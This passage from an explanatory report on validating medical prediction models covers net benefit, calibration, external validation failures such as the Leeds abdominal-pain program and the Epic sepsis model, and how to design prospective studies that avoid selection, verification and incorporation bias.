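At the threshold *t*, the two sides are equal, so harm / benefit = *t* / (1 − *t*). With a threshold of 5%, this ratio is 1 to 19, so finding one patient with the disease is worth up to 19 unnecessary tests. Choosing a threshold is therefore a medical judgement. Van Calster and colleagues give a range of 5% to 40% for more extensive surgery on an ovarian tumour, based on discussions with clinicians in several countries. Patients may weigh the harms differently from clinicians, and Washington University notes that BayPAD's developers did not ask any patients.

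Net benefit uses the same ratio to score a network's decisions:

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

If 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a network flags 45 of them and 300 of the others at a threshold of 5%, its net benefit is 45/1,000 − 300/1,000 × 1/19, or 0.029. This is as good as finding 29 patients with the disease and raising no false alarms.

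That score should be compared with the scores for testing everyone and testing nobody, since doctors could do either without the network. Testing everyone finds all 50 patients but causes 950 unnecessary tests, so it scores 50/1,000 − 950/1,000 × 1/19, or 0. Testing nobody also scores 0, so the network is better than both. Compared with testing everyone, the network misses five patients and avoids 650 unnecessary tests, or 130 for each missed patient. If missing one patient were worse than 130 unnecessary tests, testing everyone would be better.

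A badly calibrated network can be worse than no network. Suppose BayPAD gives 100 patients a probability of 4%, and the doctor tests only patients at 5% or above. According to the fitted line, about 12 of the 100 have an embolism. Testing none of them misses those 12 and avoids 88 unnecessary tests. A 5% threshold treats one missed embolism as equal to 19 unnecessary tests, so avoiding 88 tests makes up for missing only four or five patients. The doctor would have done better to ignore the network and test all 100.

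Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, can mislead because it counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. The adjustment to ADNEX described earlier, which caught about 13 more cancers but raised about 105 more false alarms, lowered its accuracy at a threshold of 10% from 79% to 69%. But at this threshold one cancer found is worth nine false alarms, so the extra alarms offset only about 12 of the extra cancers found, and the net benefit rose slightly. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when a disease is rare. Among patients like those in the Italian hospitals, 4% of whom had an embolism, a program that never diagnosed one would be 96% accurate.

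Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and warn against 15 of them, including accuracy at most thresholds. The journal version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends always reporting the area under the ROC curve, a calibration plot, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. It also recommends plotting the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. Researchers should calculate net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds and plot it as a decision curve, so that doctors can find the net benefit at the threshold they use. For ADNEX, the net benefit at a 10% threshold was 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for extensive surgery on everyone. The gain is small, despite an excellent concordance index of 0.91, because almost half of the women had cancer and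 the threshold was low.

### A network built for a 2% threshold

In *Derivation and Validation of a Bayesian Network to Predict Pretest Probability* (2005), Kline, Novobilski and colleagues built a network to identify emergency patients whose chance of a clot in the veins or lungs was 2% or less, so that doctors could skip even the blood test for clotting. They used 25 items of history and examination recorded for 3,145 patients between 1996 and 2002. They then tested the network on 1,423 other patients, whom researchers had enrolled prospectively and followed for 90 days. Of these, 114 (about 8%) had a clot.

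The network gave 711 patients, half of the total, a clot probability of 2% or less. Of these, 11 (1.5%) had a clot, so the rate for the group as a whole was below the threshold. In the other half, about 14% had a clot.

At a threshold of 2%, missing one patient with a clot is as bad as doing 49 unnecessary tests. The network avoids 700 unnecessary tests and misses 11 patients, which is as bad as doing 539. By this measure, using the network is better than testing everyone, but the margin is small. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of clots in the low-risk group runs from 0.8% to 2.8%. At 2.8%, about 20 of the 711 patients would have a clot, and testing everyone would be better. The paper's summary figure of 98.5% correctly classified also doesn't show that the 11 missed patients are about a tenth of all those with a clot.

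The reference standard adds some uncertainty. Washington University notes in a separate appraisal that patients in the validation group had imaging only if their clotting test was abnormal. Follow-up should have caught most clots that later caused illness, but it could have missed a small clot that caused no trouble.

This problem could get worse once doctors rely on a network. If they stop testing patients with low probabilities, some clots will never enter the records, and the low probabilities will look more accurate than they are. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that when a model guides treatment, its prediction can influence the treatment in a way that makes the prediction come true. The model can then appear well calibrated in use while it harms patients.

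### Why rare diseases are hard to check

Suppose a network gives 100 patients a 2% probability of a disease, and two of them have it. The observed rate matches the prediction, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 7%. A doctor whose threshold for testing is 2% can't tell from this result whether these patients need a test. Even with 1,000 such patients and 20 cases, the interval would run from 1.2% to 3.1%.

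For the cardiopulmonary network, 440 patients had a verdict on pneumonia, and 16 of them had the disease. Dividing the 440 into ten groups for a calibration plot would leave an average of fewer than two cases in each. Comparing the total of the network's probabilities with the number of cases takes less data and checks whether the probabilities are right on average. But even if the total were exactly 16, the match could be due to chance, and the probabilities could still be off by 40% or more on average.

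Van Calster and colleagues mention early advice to include 100 to 200 patients with the disease in a validation study. If the disease affects one in 500 emergency patients, a study would need to enroll about 50,000 of them to find 100 cases.

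## Does accuracy survive a move to another hospital?

Few emergency departments could supply 50,000 patients for one study, so researchers would have to recruit at several hospitals. A network that is accurate at one hospital may not be accurate at another. Doctors saw this problem early on in simple programs that applied Bayes' rule to a short list of diseases.

### From London to Stockholm

One of these programs diagnosed the cause of jaundice, a yellowing of the skin that can come from hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer. It came from London, where doctors had interviewed and examined 319 jaundiced patients. Researchers tested it on 144 consecutive patients at two Stockholm hospitals, recording 82 items of history, examination and laboratory results. The program chose the correct diagnostic group, out of 12, for 49% of the Stockholm patients.

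The program did better on easier questions. It recognised every case of acute viral hepatitis, and it was 87% accurate at separating "medical" jaundice from "surgical" jaundice, which usually means a blocked bile duct. Most of its errors were in telling cancerous blockages from non-cancerous ones and one cancer from another. A Swedish doctor might have used it to decide whether to call a surgeon, but not to predict what the surgeon would find.

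The researchers also reclassified the same 144 patients using those patients' own data in place of the London data. This time 97% of the answers were right, and the probabilities were well calibrated. However, the 97% is apparent performance, because the same patients were used both to estimate the frequencies and to test the results, so it does not prove that local data solve the problem.

With so few patients, the difference can be large. Even if every item could only be present or absent, 82 items and 12 groups would require 984 frequencies, and the groups averaged only 12 patients each. Suppose one of 12 gallstone patients had a rare finding that none of the other 132 patients had. Its frequency would be 1 in 12 in the gallstone group and zero in every other group. When the program classifies this patient again, the finding rules out every diagnosis except the correct one. In a new patient,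 the same finding may point to the wrong disease. Replacing the zeros with small numbers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

A fairer test would have been to classify each patient using frequencies calculated from the other 143. The result could have been far below 97%. The researchers concluded only that the London program could not be used directly in a Swedish hospital, and that the local results justified prospective studies.

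The move to Sweden may not explain all of the poor result either. The program would have made some of the same mistakes on new patients in London, so its accuracy on those patients is the proper comparison.

### The Leeds program in Scotland

The Leeds program for acute abdominal pain was tested much more widely. It was right in 91.8% of cases at its home hospital in 1972, but its accuracy was 68.2% in a British multicentre trial published in 1986. Danish doctors tried it on patients in Copenhagen, and hospitals in 19 countries later took part in a European project. Hasman judges that other hospitals could use the program successfully, but only after much extra work, such as training the clinicians.

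A later test in Scotland produced worse results. *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989) compared the original program, an amended version and the clinicians on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals chosen to represent a range of practice.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct, across the three hospitals |
|---|---|
| Original program | 48% to 59% |
| Amended program | 56% to 62% |
| Clinicians | 65% at each |

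If the hospitals contributed similar numbers of cases, each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the original program's 11-point spread. Harder cases at one hospital are also an unlikely explanation, since the clinicians did equally well at all three. The amendments recovered part of the lost accuracy, but even at its best hospital the amended program was three points less accurate than the clinicians.

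The paper concludes that systems using Bayes' formula have "no useful role in the diagnosis of acute abdominal pain". That goes further than the evidence, because the study tested only two programs and compared them with clinicians, whereas a doctor who consults a program can still overrule it. The fall in accuracy from 91.8% also has causes other than distance. For example, a research assistant entered the data in the early Leeds work, and busy clinicians elsewhere may have been less careful.

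### When the diseases are more or less common

Hasman's first explanation for the difficulties is referral policy. Family doctors in one region may send every patient with abdominal pain to hospital, while those in another send only the worst cases, so the same diseases arrive in different proportions. The two groups of jaundiced patients differed in this way, with more acute viral hepatitis, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis in London, and more alcoholic cirrhosis and Gilbert's syndrome (a harmless inherited condition) in Stockholm.

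A difference in how common a disease is can greatly change the probability of a diagnosis. In the sample behind the cardiopulmonary network, 68 of 722 patients (9.4%) had a pulmonary embolism. Suppose a set of findings occurs in 60% of patients with an embolism and 3% of those without. The likelihood ratio is then 20 (60% divided by 3%). The table compares 1,000 patients at a hospital where embolism is as common as in the sample with 1,000 at a hospital where only 1% have one.

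| | 9.4% have an embolism | 1% have an embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Embolism and these findings | 56 | 6 |
| These findings without an embolism | 27 | 30 |
| Probability of embolism given the findings | 67% | 17% |

If the network were moved from the first hospital to the second without adjustment, it would still output 67%, and doctors might start treating a group in which five out of six patients have no embolism.

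Developers can repair this error by changing the prior:

corrected odds = reported odds × (prior odds at the new hospital / prior odds at the old one)

Here the reported odds are about 2.08, and the prior odds fall from 0.104 to 0.0101. Multiplying the reported odds by 0.0101/0.104 gives corrected odds of 0.20, or a probability of 17%. The same factor corrects every patient's odds, whatever the findings. But this works only if the findings are as common as before both among patients with the disease and among patients without it.

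If the new hospital also sees more pneumonia, and pneumonia can produce the same findings as an embolism, more patients without an embolism will have those findings. The developers therefore have to update the frequencies of the competing diseases as well as that of embolism.

Adjusting a disease's probability to match its rate at the new hospital can also correct too much if the network includes risk factors. Suppose an arrow runs from recent surgery to embolism, and embolisms are rarer at the new hospital only because fewer of its patients have had an operation. Once a doctor enters "no recent surgery", the network already gives a lower probability of embolism. Lowering that probability for every patient would count the same difference twice.

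### When a new prior cannot help

The Stockholm patients were also six years older on average than the London patients, and they had reached hospital about two weeks sooner after their first symptom. Nausea, vomiting, weight loss, itching and dark urine were less common among them, even after the researchers allowed for the different mix of diseases. The researchers considered admission policy an important reason. Patients who arrive two weeks earlier have had less time to lose weight, so weight loss is less common among patients with the same disease, and adjusting the disease frequencies will not correct for this.

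A change in what doctors mean by a word has the same effect and is harder to notice. The Leeds team had tested how consistently clinicians interpreted each item, dropped the items with wide disagreement, and defined the rest precisely. Clinicians at other hospitals still understood some of the terms differently, and Hasman warns that using the system "may also become dangerous under such circumstances".

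In an invented example, 25% of patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis at both the old hospital and the new one. Doctors at the old hospital record "guarding" only if the abdominal muscles stay rigid, which they find in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 10% of the others. Doctors at the new hospital record it whenever a patient tenses those muscles at all, which they find in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 40% of the others.

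| Finding entered | Program's probability of appendicitis | Correct probability at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding | 67% | 40% |
| No guarding | 13% | 10% |

A surgeon might operate at a 67% probability of appendicitis but wait and watch at 40%. Appendicitis is equally common at both hospitals, so comparing disease frequencies would not reveal the problem. Lowering the prior until the first row was right would reduce the second row to 5%, half the true risk. The only remedies are to have the doctors use the old definition or to measure the frequencies again under the new definition.

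Some patients will have a disease that is not on the program's list. The Leeds program divided 100% among seven diagnoses, so at least one diagnosis would look plausible for every patient. Suppose a woman has an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, and this condition is not on the list. Her findings might occur in only one in 1,000 patients with appendicitis and one in 20,000 with any other listed diagnosis. If appendicitis is as common as the other listed diagnoses combined, the program will give it a probability of 95%, because her findings are rare in appendicitis but even rarer in the others.

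Hasman notes that clinicians therefore had to judge which patients to enter. A new group of users may judge differently. Lengthening the list is not an easy solution, because performance fell when the developers tried to cover gynaecological disorders and indigestion as well.

### The Epic sepsis model

The same problem has occurred in later models, including ones that do not use Bayes' rule. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical records software, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model was a form of logistic regression, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

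In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It still raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those alerts was for a patient with sepsis.

Much of this gap may come from the reference standard. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh added that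 Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two groups defined sepsis differently.

A later study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer, and more patients with several illnesses (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external results for the model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

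Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, with a different algorithm that each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same systems.

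This is a clear improvement, but how much of it came from local tuning is unknown. The algorithm and the definition of sepsis had also changed, and every site had tuned its model, so Wong and colleagues had no untuned version for comparison. The sites also still needed different alert thresholds. Detecting 60% of the scored sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more of its patients with sepsis.

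Some models stay accurate when they move to another hospital. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke University's hospitals at four emergency departments in another health system, where the area under the curve was between 0.91 and 0.96.

### Designing an external validation

Researchers first freeze the network, including its thresholds and the rules for entering findings. If they correct a probability after seeing the first results, they have used those patients' data to refine the network.

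They then choose hospitals that differ in ways likely to affect accuracy. Wong and colleagues included academic centres, community hospitals and a hospital that mainly serves poorer patients. The Italian records cover only admitted patients, so an obvious choice for the cardiopulmonary network would be an emergency department, with the study also including people who go home the same day.

Each hospital should enrol consecutive patients with the relevant complaint, as the Stockholm study did, and use the same reference standard. Selecting only patients with definite embolisms and obviously healthy people would make the ranking look easier than it is. The study must also keep patients whose disease is not on the network's list, since doctors will see them in practice.

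Excluding patients from an evaluation can change its result considerably. Epic advises against using the second version's scores in the first hour of care if there is no blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model detected 60% of the remaining Michigan cases, or 42% of all cases there if the excluded ones are counted as missed.

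Results for each hospital should come before any average, because an average of widely varying results is a poor predictor of performance at any one hospital. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined the studies of the first Epic model into a single figure of 0.65, but it also estimated that 99.7% of the variation between their results was due to something other than chance.

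A good study design can also show why accuracy fell. Researchers could test three versions of the network: the frozen original, one with the new hospital's disease frequencies, and one with all its probabilities updated on local data. If the second version does well, the disease mix was the main problem. If only the third does well, the findings or their definitions have changed. The researchers need to update the network on one group of patients and score all three versions on another. The 97% figure from Stockholm came from a test without this separation.

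Developers with records from several hospitals can check for a loss of accuracy between hospitals before they look for outside partners. The cardiopulmonary team pooled patients from six hospitals. It could have estimated the probabilities from five, tested the network on the sixth, and repeated this until each hospital had served as the test. With 68 embolisms, an average of about 11 per hospital, the score for each hospital would have been imprecise, but a large drop in accuracy might still have been visible.

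### Validated for whom?

Wong and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Van Calster, Steyerberg, Wynants and van Smeden titled *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. The failures above support that view. A validation study measures performance in particular hospitals over a particular period. Another hospital may admit different patients or use words differently, and a hospital in the study may change its admission policy a year later.

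The slogan is too pessimistic if taken literally, because it would make every external test pointless. Good results at several dissimilar hospitals make a sharp drop in accuracy at the next one less likely, though they don't rule it out. If a fifth health system is no more unusual than the four that Wong and colleagues studied, it still has a one in five chance of having the lowest score of the five.

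A hospital can adjust the network to its own patients before using it, which is called local recalibration. The smallest adjustment changes only the disease frequencies. A larger one also corrects the calibration slope, and an even larger one revises the probabilities of individual findings. Larger adjustments can correct more kinds of error but need more data.

Developers of a Bayesian network can make the largest of these adjustments by treating each old probability as if it came from a chosen number of patients, as the doctors did with their estimates for the cardiopulmonary network. In the guarding example, the old table gives a frequency of 10% in patients without appendicitis. If the hospital treats that figure as worth 50 patients and then finds guarding in 40 of 100 of its own patients without appendicitis, the new estimate is 45 out of 150, or 30%. If it treats the old figure as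 worth 1,000 patients, the estimate rises only to 13%. The developers have to choose this weight, and a wrong choice either preserves the old error or discards useful information.

Small hospitals may not have enough patients even for the simplest adjustment. If a hospital finds five embolisms among 500 patients, its best estimate of the frequency is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. For a patient whose findings have a likelihood ratio of 20, the corrected probability of embolism could be anywhere from 6% to 32%.

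Recalibration also builds the hospital's diagnostic errors into the network. If its doctors overlook many embolisms, its records will understate how often they occur, and the recalibrated network will make doctors less likely to look for them. Defining the disease is a related difficulty. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) found that the performance of a locally trained sepsis model varied considerably with the definition of sepsis.

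Epic also advises its customers to validate and customise models locally, a company spokesperson told TechTarget for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. But as of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model, according to Wong and colleagues. If a hospital does adjust its model, the new version's accuracy is unknown until someone tests it on patients whose data were not used in the adjustment.

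## What must be collected prospectively, and how?

The gaps in the 722 Italian records show what Magrini and colleagues' planned prospective study would have to do differently. Doctors and nurses wrote the records while treating patients, and several of the gaps can make a network look more accurate than it is.

### Patients who went home

The records cover only patients admitted to a hospital. They leave out anyone who came in with chest pain and went home the same day, including patients whose embolism the doctors missed. This causes selection bias, in which the way patients enter a study distorts its result.

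Suppose 1,000 people arrive with chest pain or breathlessness, and 50 of them have an embolism. The doctors admit 45 of the 50 and send home five with mild symptoms. The network detects 43 of the 45 but only one of the five, because it relies on the same symptoms as the doctors. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it detects, would be 96% in a study of admitted patients but is 88% among all 50. The study would leave out the four patients whom both the doctors and the network missed, who most needed a second opinion.

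The remedy is to enrol consecutive patients by presenting complaint as they arrive, including at night and at weekends. The Italian study sampled by four symptoms (breathlessness, chest pain, fainting and palpitations), which would also work as entry criteria. If staff choose whom to enrol, they may skip people who are confused, very ill or in a hurry to leave.

Researchers also have to follow up the patients who go home, as Kline and colleagues did for 90 days. If 600 patients go home and the researchers lose touch with 60, even two embolisms among the lost patients would matter in a study with only 50 embolisms. Careful researchers would recalculate the sensitivity assuming that a few of the lost patients had an embolism.

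Strict entry rules can also cause selection bias. Perkins, Yet and colleagues (2021), in *Early Identification of Trauma-induced Coagulopathy*, built a Bayesian network to predict which badly injured patients will develop a clotting disorder that makes their bleeding worse. They used knowledge of the disorder's causes and data from 600 patients. *Early Identification of Acute Traumatic Coagulopathy Using Clinical Prediction Tools*, a systematic review, reports that they validated the network prospectively on 491 patients from three hospitals. The study excluded people who took anticoagulants, had liver disease or a bleeding disorder, or had been injured more than two hours before arrival.

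These exclusions make it easier to attribute abnormal clotting to the injury. But a doctor treating an unconscious patient may not know whether that patient takes anticoagulants, and the study can't show how well the network works for people who do.

### Blanks in the record

More than half of the values in the Italian dataset are missing. Only 13 of the 722 patients have a result for brain natriuretic peptide, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and it was raised in 11 of them. Doctors tend to order this test when they suspect heart failure, so the 13 results are a poor guide to the levels in the other 709 patients. Squizzato and colleagues found that doctors in these hospitals used this test, the D-dimer clotting test and three kinds of scan less often than the accuracy of these tests warranted.

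When Magrini and colleagues estimated the network's probabilities, they assumed that data were "missing at random". This means that among patients with the same recorded values, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on what it would have been. The assumption can hold even when the gaps follow a pattern, for example if doctors order a test only for patients with recorded chest pain.

Magrini and colleagues argue that doctors skip a test when the findings they already have make it irrelevant, and leave a diagnosis open when those findings are insufficient. The recorded findings would then explain why a test result or diagnosis is missing, but only if doctors record everything that influences them. A doctor may, for example, order a test because a patient looks grey and frightened, but not record the patient's appearance.

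Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records. The doctors order a clotting test for the 200 who look worst, and 120 of those tests (60%) are positive. Had they tested the other 800, only 80 (10%) would have been positive, so the true rate is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A simulation that assumes the untested patients' results are missing at random would apply the 60% rate to everyone and produce 600 positive results on average.

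Magrini and colleagues also mention that a value may be missing because it was "obvious for the physician". This contradicts the assumption, since a cough could then go unrecorded because the patient clearly has one.

To reduce the number of blanks, the experts set rules for counting some of them as normal. The dataset has no missing values for cough, and it lists 85% of the patients as having no cough. Emergency notes are rarely so complete, so the experts probably counted many blanks as "no cough". But about 120 of the 722 patients had chronic lung disease, and patients with this disease may not report a cough, according to the paper's own comment on the first fictitious case.

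The recorded data cannot show whether values are missing at random, because checking would require the missing values. A prospective study can collect values that would otherwise be missing. Staff would record a fixed set of findings for every patient, such as the main symptoms, temperature, pulse, oxygen level and heart tracing, and mark each symptom as present, absent or not assessed. The network accepts up to 167 findings, which is too many to record in a busy emergency department, so the researchers would have to choose those that most affect the dangerous diagnoses.

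When a test is too expensive or risky to give to everyone, researchers can give it to a random sample of the patients whose doctors did not order it. In the example, testing 80 of the 800 would produce about eight positive results, showing that the rate in this group is closer to 10% than 60%. Testing a random sample is easier to justify for a blood test than for a CT scan, which exposes the patient to radiation.

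Complete data can make the test unrealistic, because doctors who use the network later will leave some findings blank. Researchers can run the network twice on each patient, once with the full set of findings and once with only those the doctor would normally have recorded. If the network is much less accurate with the smaller set, hospitals need to improve how they collect findings before they use it.

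### Who decides what the patient had?

Experts used the discharge diagnosis to fill in some of the disease states missing from the Italian data, so any mistakes by the treating doctors became part of the reference standard.

A prospective study can use adjudication, in which a panel of clinicians decides what each patient had. The panel members should not have helped build the network and should not see its output. Each reads the whole record, including later tests and follow-up, and reaches a verdict before discussing the case with the others. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists expert consensus, additional tests and later outcomes as possible reference standards for tasks on which experts often disagree.

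The study should report how often the panel members agreed before their discussion, with an allowance for chance. If two reviewers each diagnose an embolism in a random 5% of patients, they will agree on 90.5% of the patients without reading a single record. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 96% sounds excellent, but here it gives a kappa of only (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.58.

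*Clinical decision support system using hierarchical fuzzy diagnosis model for migraine* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a headache program at a Beijing hospital on old records and on patients as they arrived. The program uses diagnostic rules with gradual boundaries, not a Bayesian network, but the comparison between the two tests is relevant to any diagnostic system. For the old records, three headache experts reconfirmed the existing diagnosis. In the prospective study, a neurologist interviewed each patient and entered the symptoms. Three experts then saw the patient the same day and made independent diagnoses, and the majority decided the final diagnosis.

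| Experts' diagnosis | Program agreed, old records | Program agreed, prospective study |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine without aura | 128 of 131 (98%) | 164 of 179 (92%) |
| Tension-type headache | 69 of 70 (99%) | 106 of 115 (92%) |
| Probable migraine | 73 of 80 (91%) | 53 of 62 (85%) |
| Probable tension-type headache | 40 of 44 (91%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| All | 310 of 325 (95%) | 344 of 380 (91%) |

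The program's error rate rose from 5% to 9%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason is that the experts who reviewed old records already knew the first doctor's diagnosis and worked from that doctor's description of the symptoms. Yin and colleagues also dropped 18 old records with missing data, which may have been harder cases. The patients in the two studies also differed. For example, 17% of the first group reported vomiting, compared with 51% of the second.

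Even the prospective figures may be too high, because both studies included only patients who turned out to have migraine or tension-type headache. The figures therefore don't reflect missed diagnoses of other conditions, such as brain tumours.

For some diseases, no panel can establish the true diagnosis. *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia* describes a Bayesian network that estimates which kind of germ caused a child's pneumonia, which doctors usually cannot observe directly. The researchers compared its predictions with clinically confirmed bacterial pneumonia. They acknowledged that some of those diagnoses might be wrong, but argued that an error rate below 5% would not affect their conclusions. Part of their defence is that viral-like pneumonia rarely causes fluid around the lung (3%) and never causes a positive blood culture (0%). But both figures come from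 the network itself, so a mistake in the network could also hide errors in the diagnoses used to test it.

### When an input gives away the diagnosis

Incorporation bias occurs when the network receives information that also helped establish the reference diagnosis. It probably explains the cardiopulmonary network's perfect scores for two diagnoses. With the clinical presentation alone, the concordance index was 0.86 for a collapsed lung and 0.81 for acute atrial fibrillation. Both rose to 1.00 when the team added all the other findings.

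In a collapsed lung, air escapes into the space around the lung and appears on an X-ray as a dark area without lung markings. One of the network's inputs is whether the X-ray shows such an area. The records list this finding for 23 patients, and 23 patients had a collapsed lung. If these are the same patients, the input already contained the radiologist's diagnosis, and the network only returned it.

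Doctors diagnose atrial fibrillation from the heart tracing, and "atrial arrhythmia" on the tracing is another of the network's inputs. The records show it for 191 patients, but only 31 of the 722 have a verdict of acute fibrillation. Many of the other 160 probably had a long-standing arrhythmia, and telling that apart from acute fibrillation is the difficult part of the diagnosis. The score omits 414 patients without a verdict from the doctors. If most of the 160 were among them, the score only tested whether the network could separate patients with an arrhythmia from patients without one. This could also explain the network's misplaced certainty about acute fibrillation in the sixth fictitious case.

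The score for embolism, which rose from 0.82 to 0.97, has the same weakness, because the inputs include clots seen on a CT scan. The records show such clots for 60 patients, and 68 patients had an embolism.

A good score with all the findings confirms that the network interprets an X-ray or a scan correctly, but a doctor doesn't need the network when the X-ray report already gives the diagnosis, such as a collapsed lung.

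In a prospective study, researchers can avoid most of this bias by giving the network only what the doctor knew before the definitive test, while the panel sees everything. Some bias will remain for diseases such as heart failure, which have no single decisive test, because the panel must rely partly on findings the network also uses, such as breathlessness and swollen legs.

### Patients nobody scanned

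All 722 patients are classified as having or not having a pulmonary embolism, but only 119 have a recorded CT result for clots and only 24 a lung scan, so at least 579 have neither. Some did not need a scan, for example because a negative clotting test made an embolism very unlikely. Others may have had an embolism that nobody looked for.

Verification bias arises if doctors choose whom to scan using the same findings the network uses. Suppose 100 patients have an embolism and the network would flag 80 of them, giving it a true sensitivity of 80%. The doctors never see the network's output, but they worry about the same symptoms, so they scan most of the patients it would flag and few of the others.

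| Network's answer | Patients with an embolism | Share scanned | Embolisms found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 20% | 4 |

The network flagged 72 of the 76 embolisms found in the study, so its sensitivity appears to be 95%. It actually missed 20 embolisms, but 16 of them went undetected because nobody scanned those patients.

If researchers know what share of each group had a scan, they can correct the result. Dividing the 72 embolisms found in the first group by 0.9 gives 80, and dividing the 4 found in the second by 0.2 gives 20, so the corrected sensitivity is 80 out of 100, which matches the true 80%. This correction assumes that, within each group, patients with an embolism were no more likely to get a scan than the others. It is also imprecise. If the doctors had happened to find three embolisms in the second group instead of four, the corrected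 sensitivity would be 84%, and with five it would be 76%.

It is better to decide in advance who gets a scan, using a rule that does not depend on the network or on each doctor's suspicion. Researchers can follow up everyone else, although follow-up may miss small clots.

### What the doctor knew at the time

Researchers have to record when each finding became available so that the network doesn't use information from after the time of prediction. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) warn in *STEP* that a variable may appear available in old data but be missing when a system has to make its prediction. For example, if a doctor must decide at 10:50 whether to order a CT scan, the network should use only findings available by then.

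| Time | Event | Can the network use it at 10:50? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The doctor takes the history and examines the patient | Yes |
| 10:20 | A nurse records the heart tracing and oxygen level | Yes |
| 10:25 | A nurse takes blood for a troponin test, a marker of heart damage | No, because the result arrives at 11:30 |
| 12:15 | The radiologist reports the CT scan | No |

A hospital database may list a troponin result under 10:25, when the nurse took the blood. A study that relied on that time would give the network a result the doctor did not have until 40 minutes after the decision. Researchers therefore need to record both when each sample was taken and when the doctor could see the result.

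The time when each symptom was recorded matters too, because hindsight can change how doctors describe symptoms. Once a scan has shown a clot, a doctor may remember the patient's pain as sudden and write that in the discharge letter. If someone records the symptoms on a form before the scan, the result can't affect the description.

The network's advice may also be useful at one stage and not at another, so researchers should score it at each decision. The childhood pneumonia study approximated this by running the network on four sets of inputs, each with more information than the last, in roughly the order doctors would receive it.

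### How many patients?

The number of patients depends mainly on how many have the disease and how precise the answer must be. If researchers expect a sensitivity *p* and want a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d*, the number of patients with the disease is approximately:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating a sensitivity of 95% to within three percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0009, or about 203 patients with an embolism. If 5% of enrolled patients have one, the study needs 203 / 0.05, or about 4,060 patients. The 68 embolisms in the Italian data would give a margin of about five points, even if nobody had used them to build the network.

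Including people who go home means the study must be larger, because fewer of them have an embolism. If 2% of all participants have one instead of 5%, the study needs about 10,150 people to reach 203 embolisms. Nobody knows this percentage in advance, so it is safer to keep enrolling until the study has 203 embolisms than to stop at a fixed number of people.

Finding this many patients is feasible. The six Italian hospitals admitted 17,497 people with heart and lung complaints in half a year, or about 670 a week. At that rate, they could enrol 4,060 in about six weeks. Collecting findings from every patient, following them up and adjudicating each case would be harder.

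A margin of three percentage points may still be too wide for a disease that can kill. By the same calculation as for the six fictitious cases, a network that detects the embolism in all 300 patients who have one could still have a true miss rate of 1%. To rule out a miss rate above 0.5%, the network would need to detect every embolism in about 600 patients who have one, which would require enrolling about 12,000 people if 5% have an embolism.

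The study also cannot be large enough for every disease. Only five of the 722 Italian patients had confirmed sepsis. At that rate, measuring the network's sensitivity for sepsis to within three percentage points would take about 29,000 people. The researchers have to choose a few common or dangerous diseases for the main analysis and acknowledge that the network's accuracy for the rest remains uncertain.

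These calculations assume that each patient counts once. A person who comes back three times with the same embolism provides less information than three different people.

### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, researchers run the network on live patients while hiding its output from the people treating them. This can expose failures that have little to do with medicine. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.90 on the original data. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, this fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

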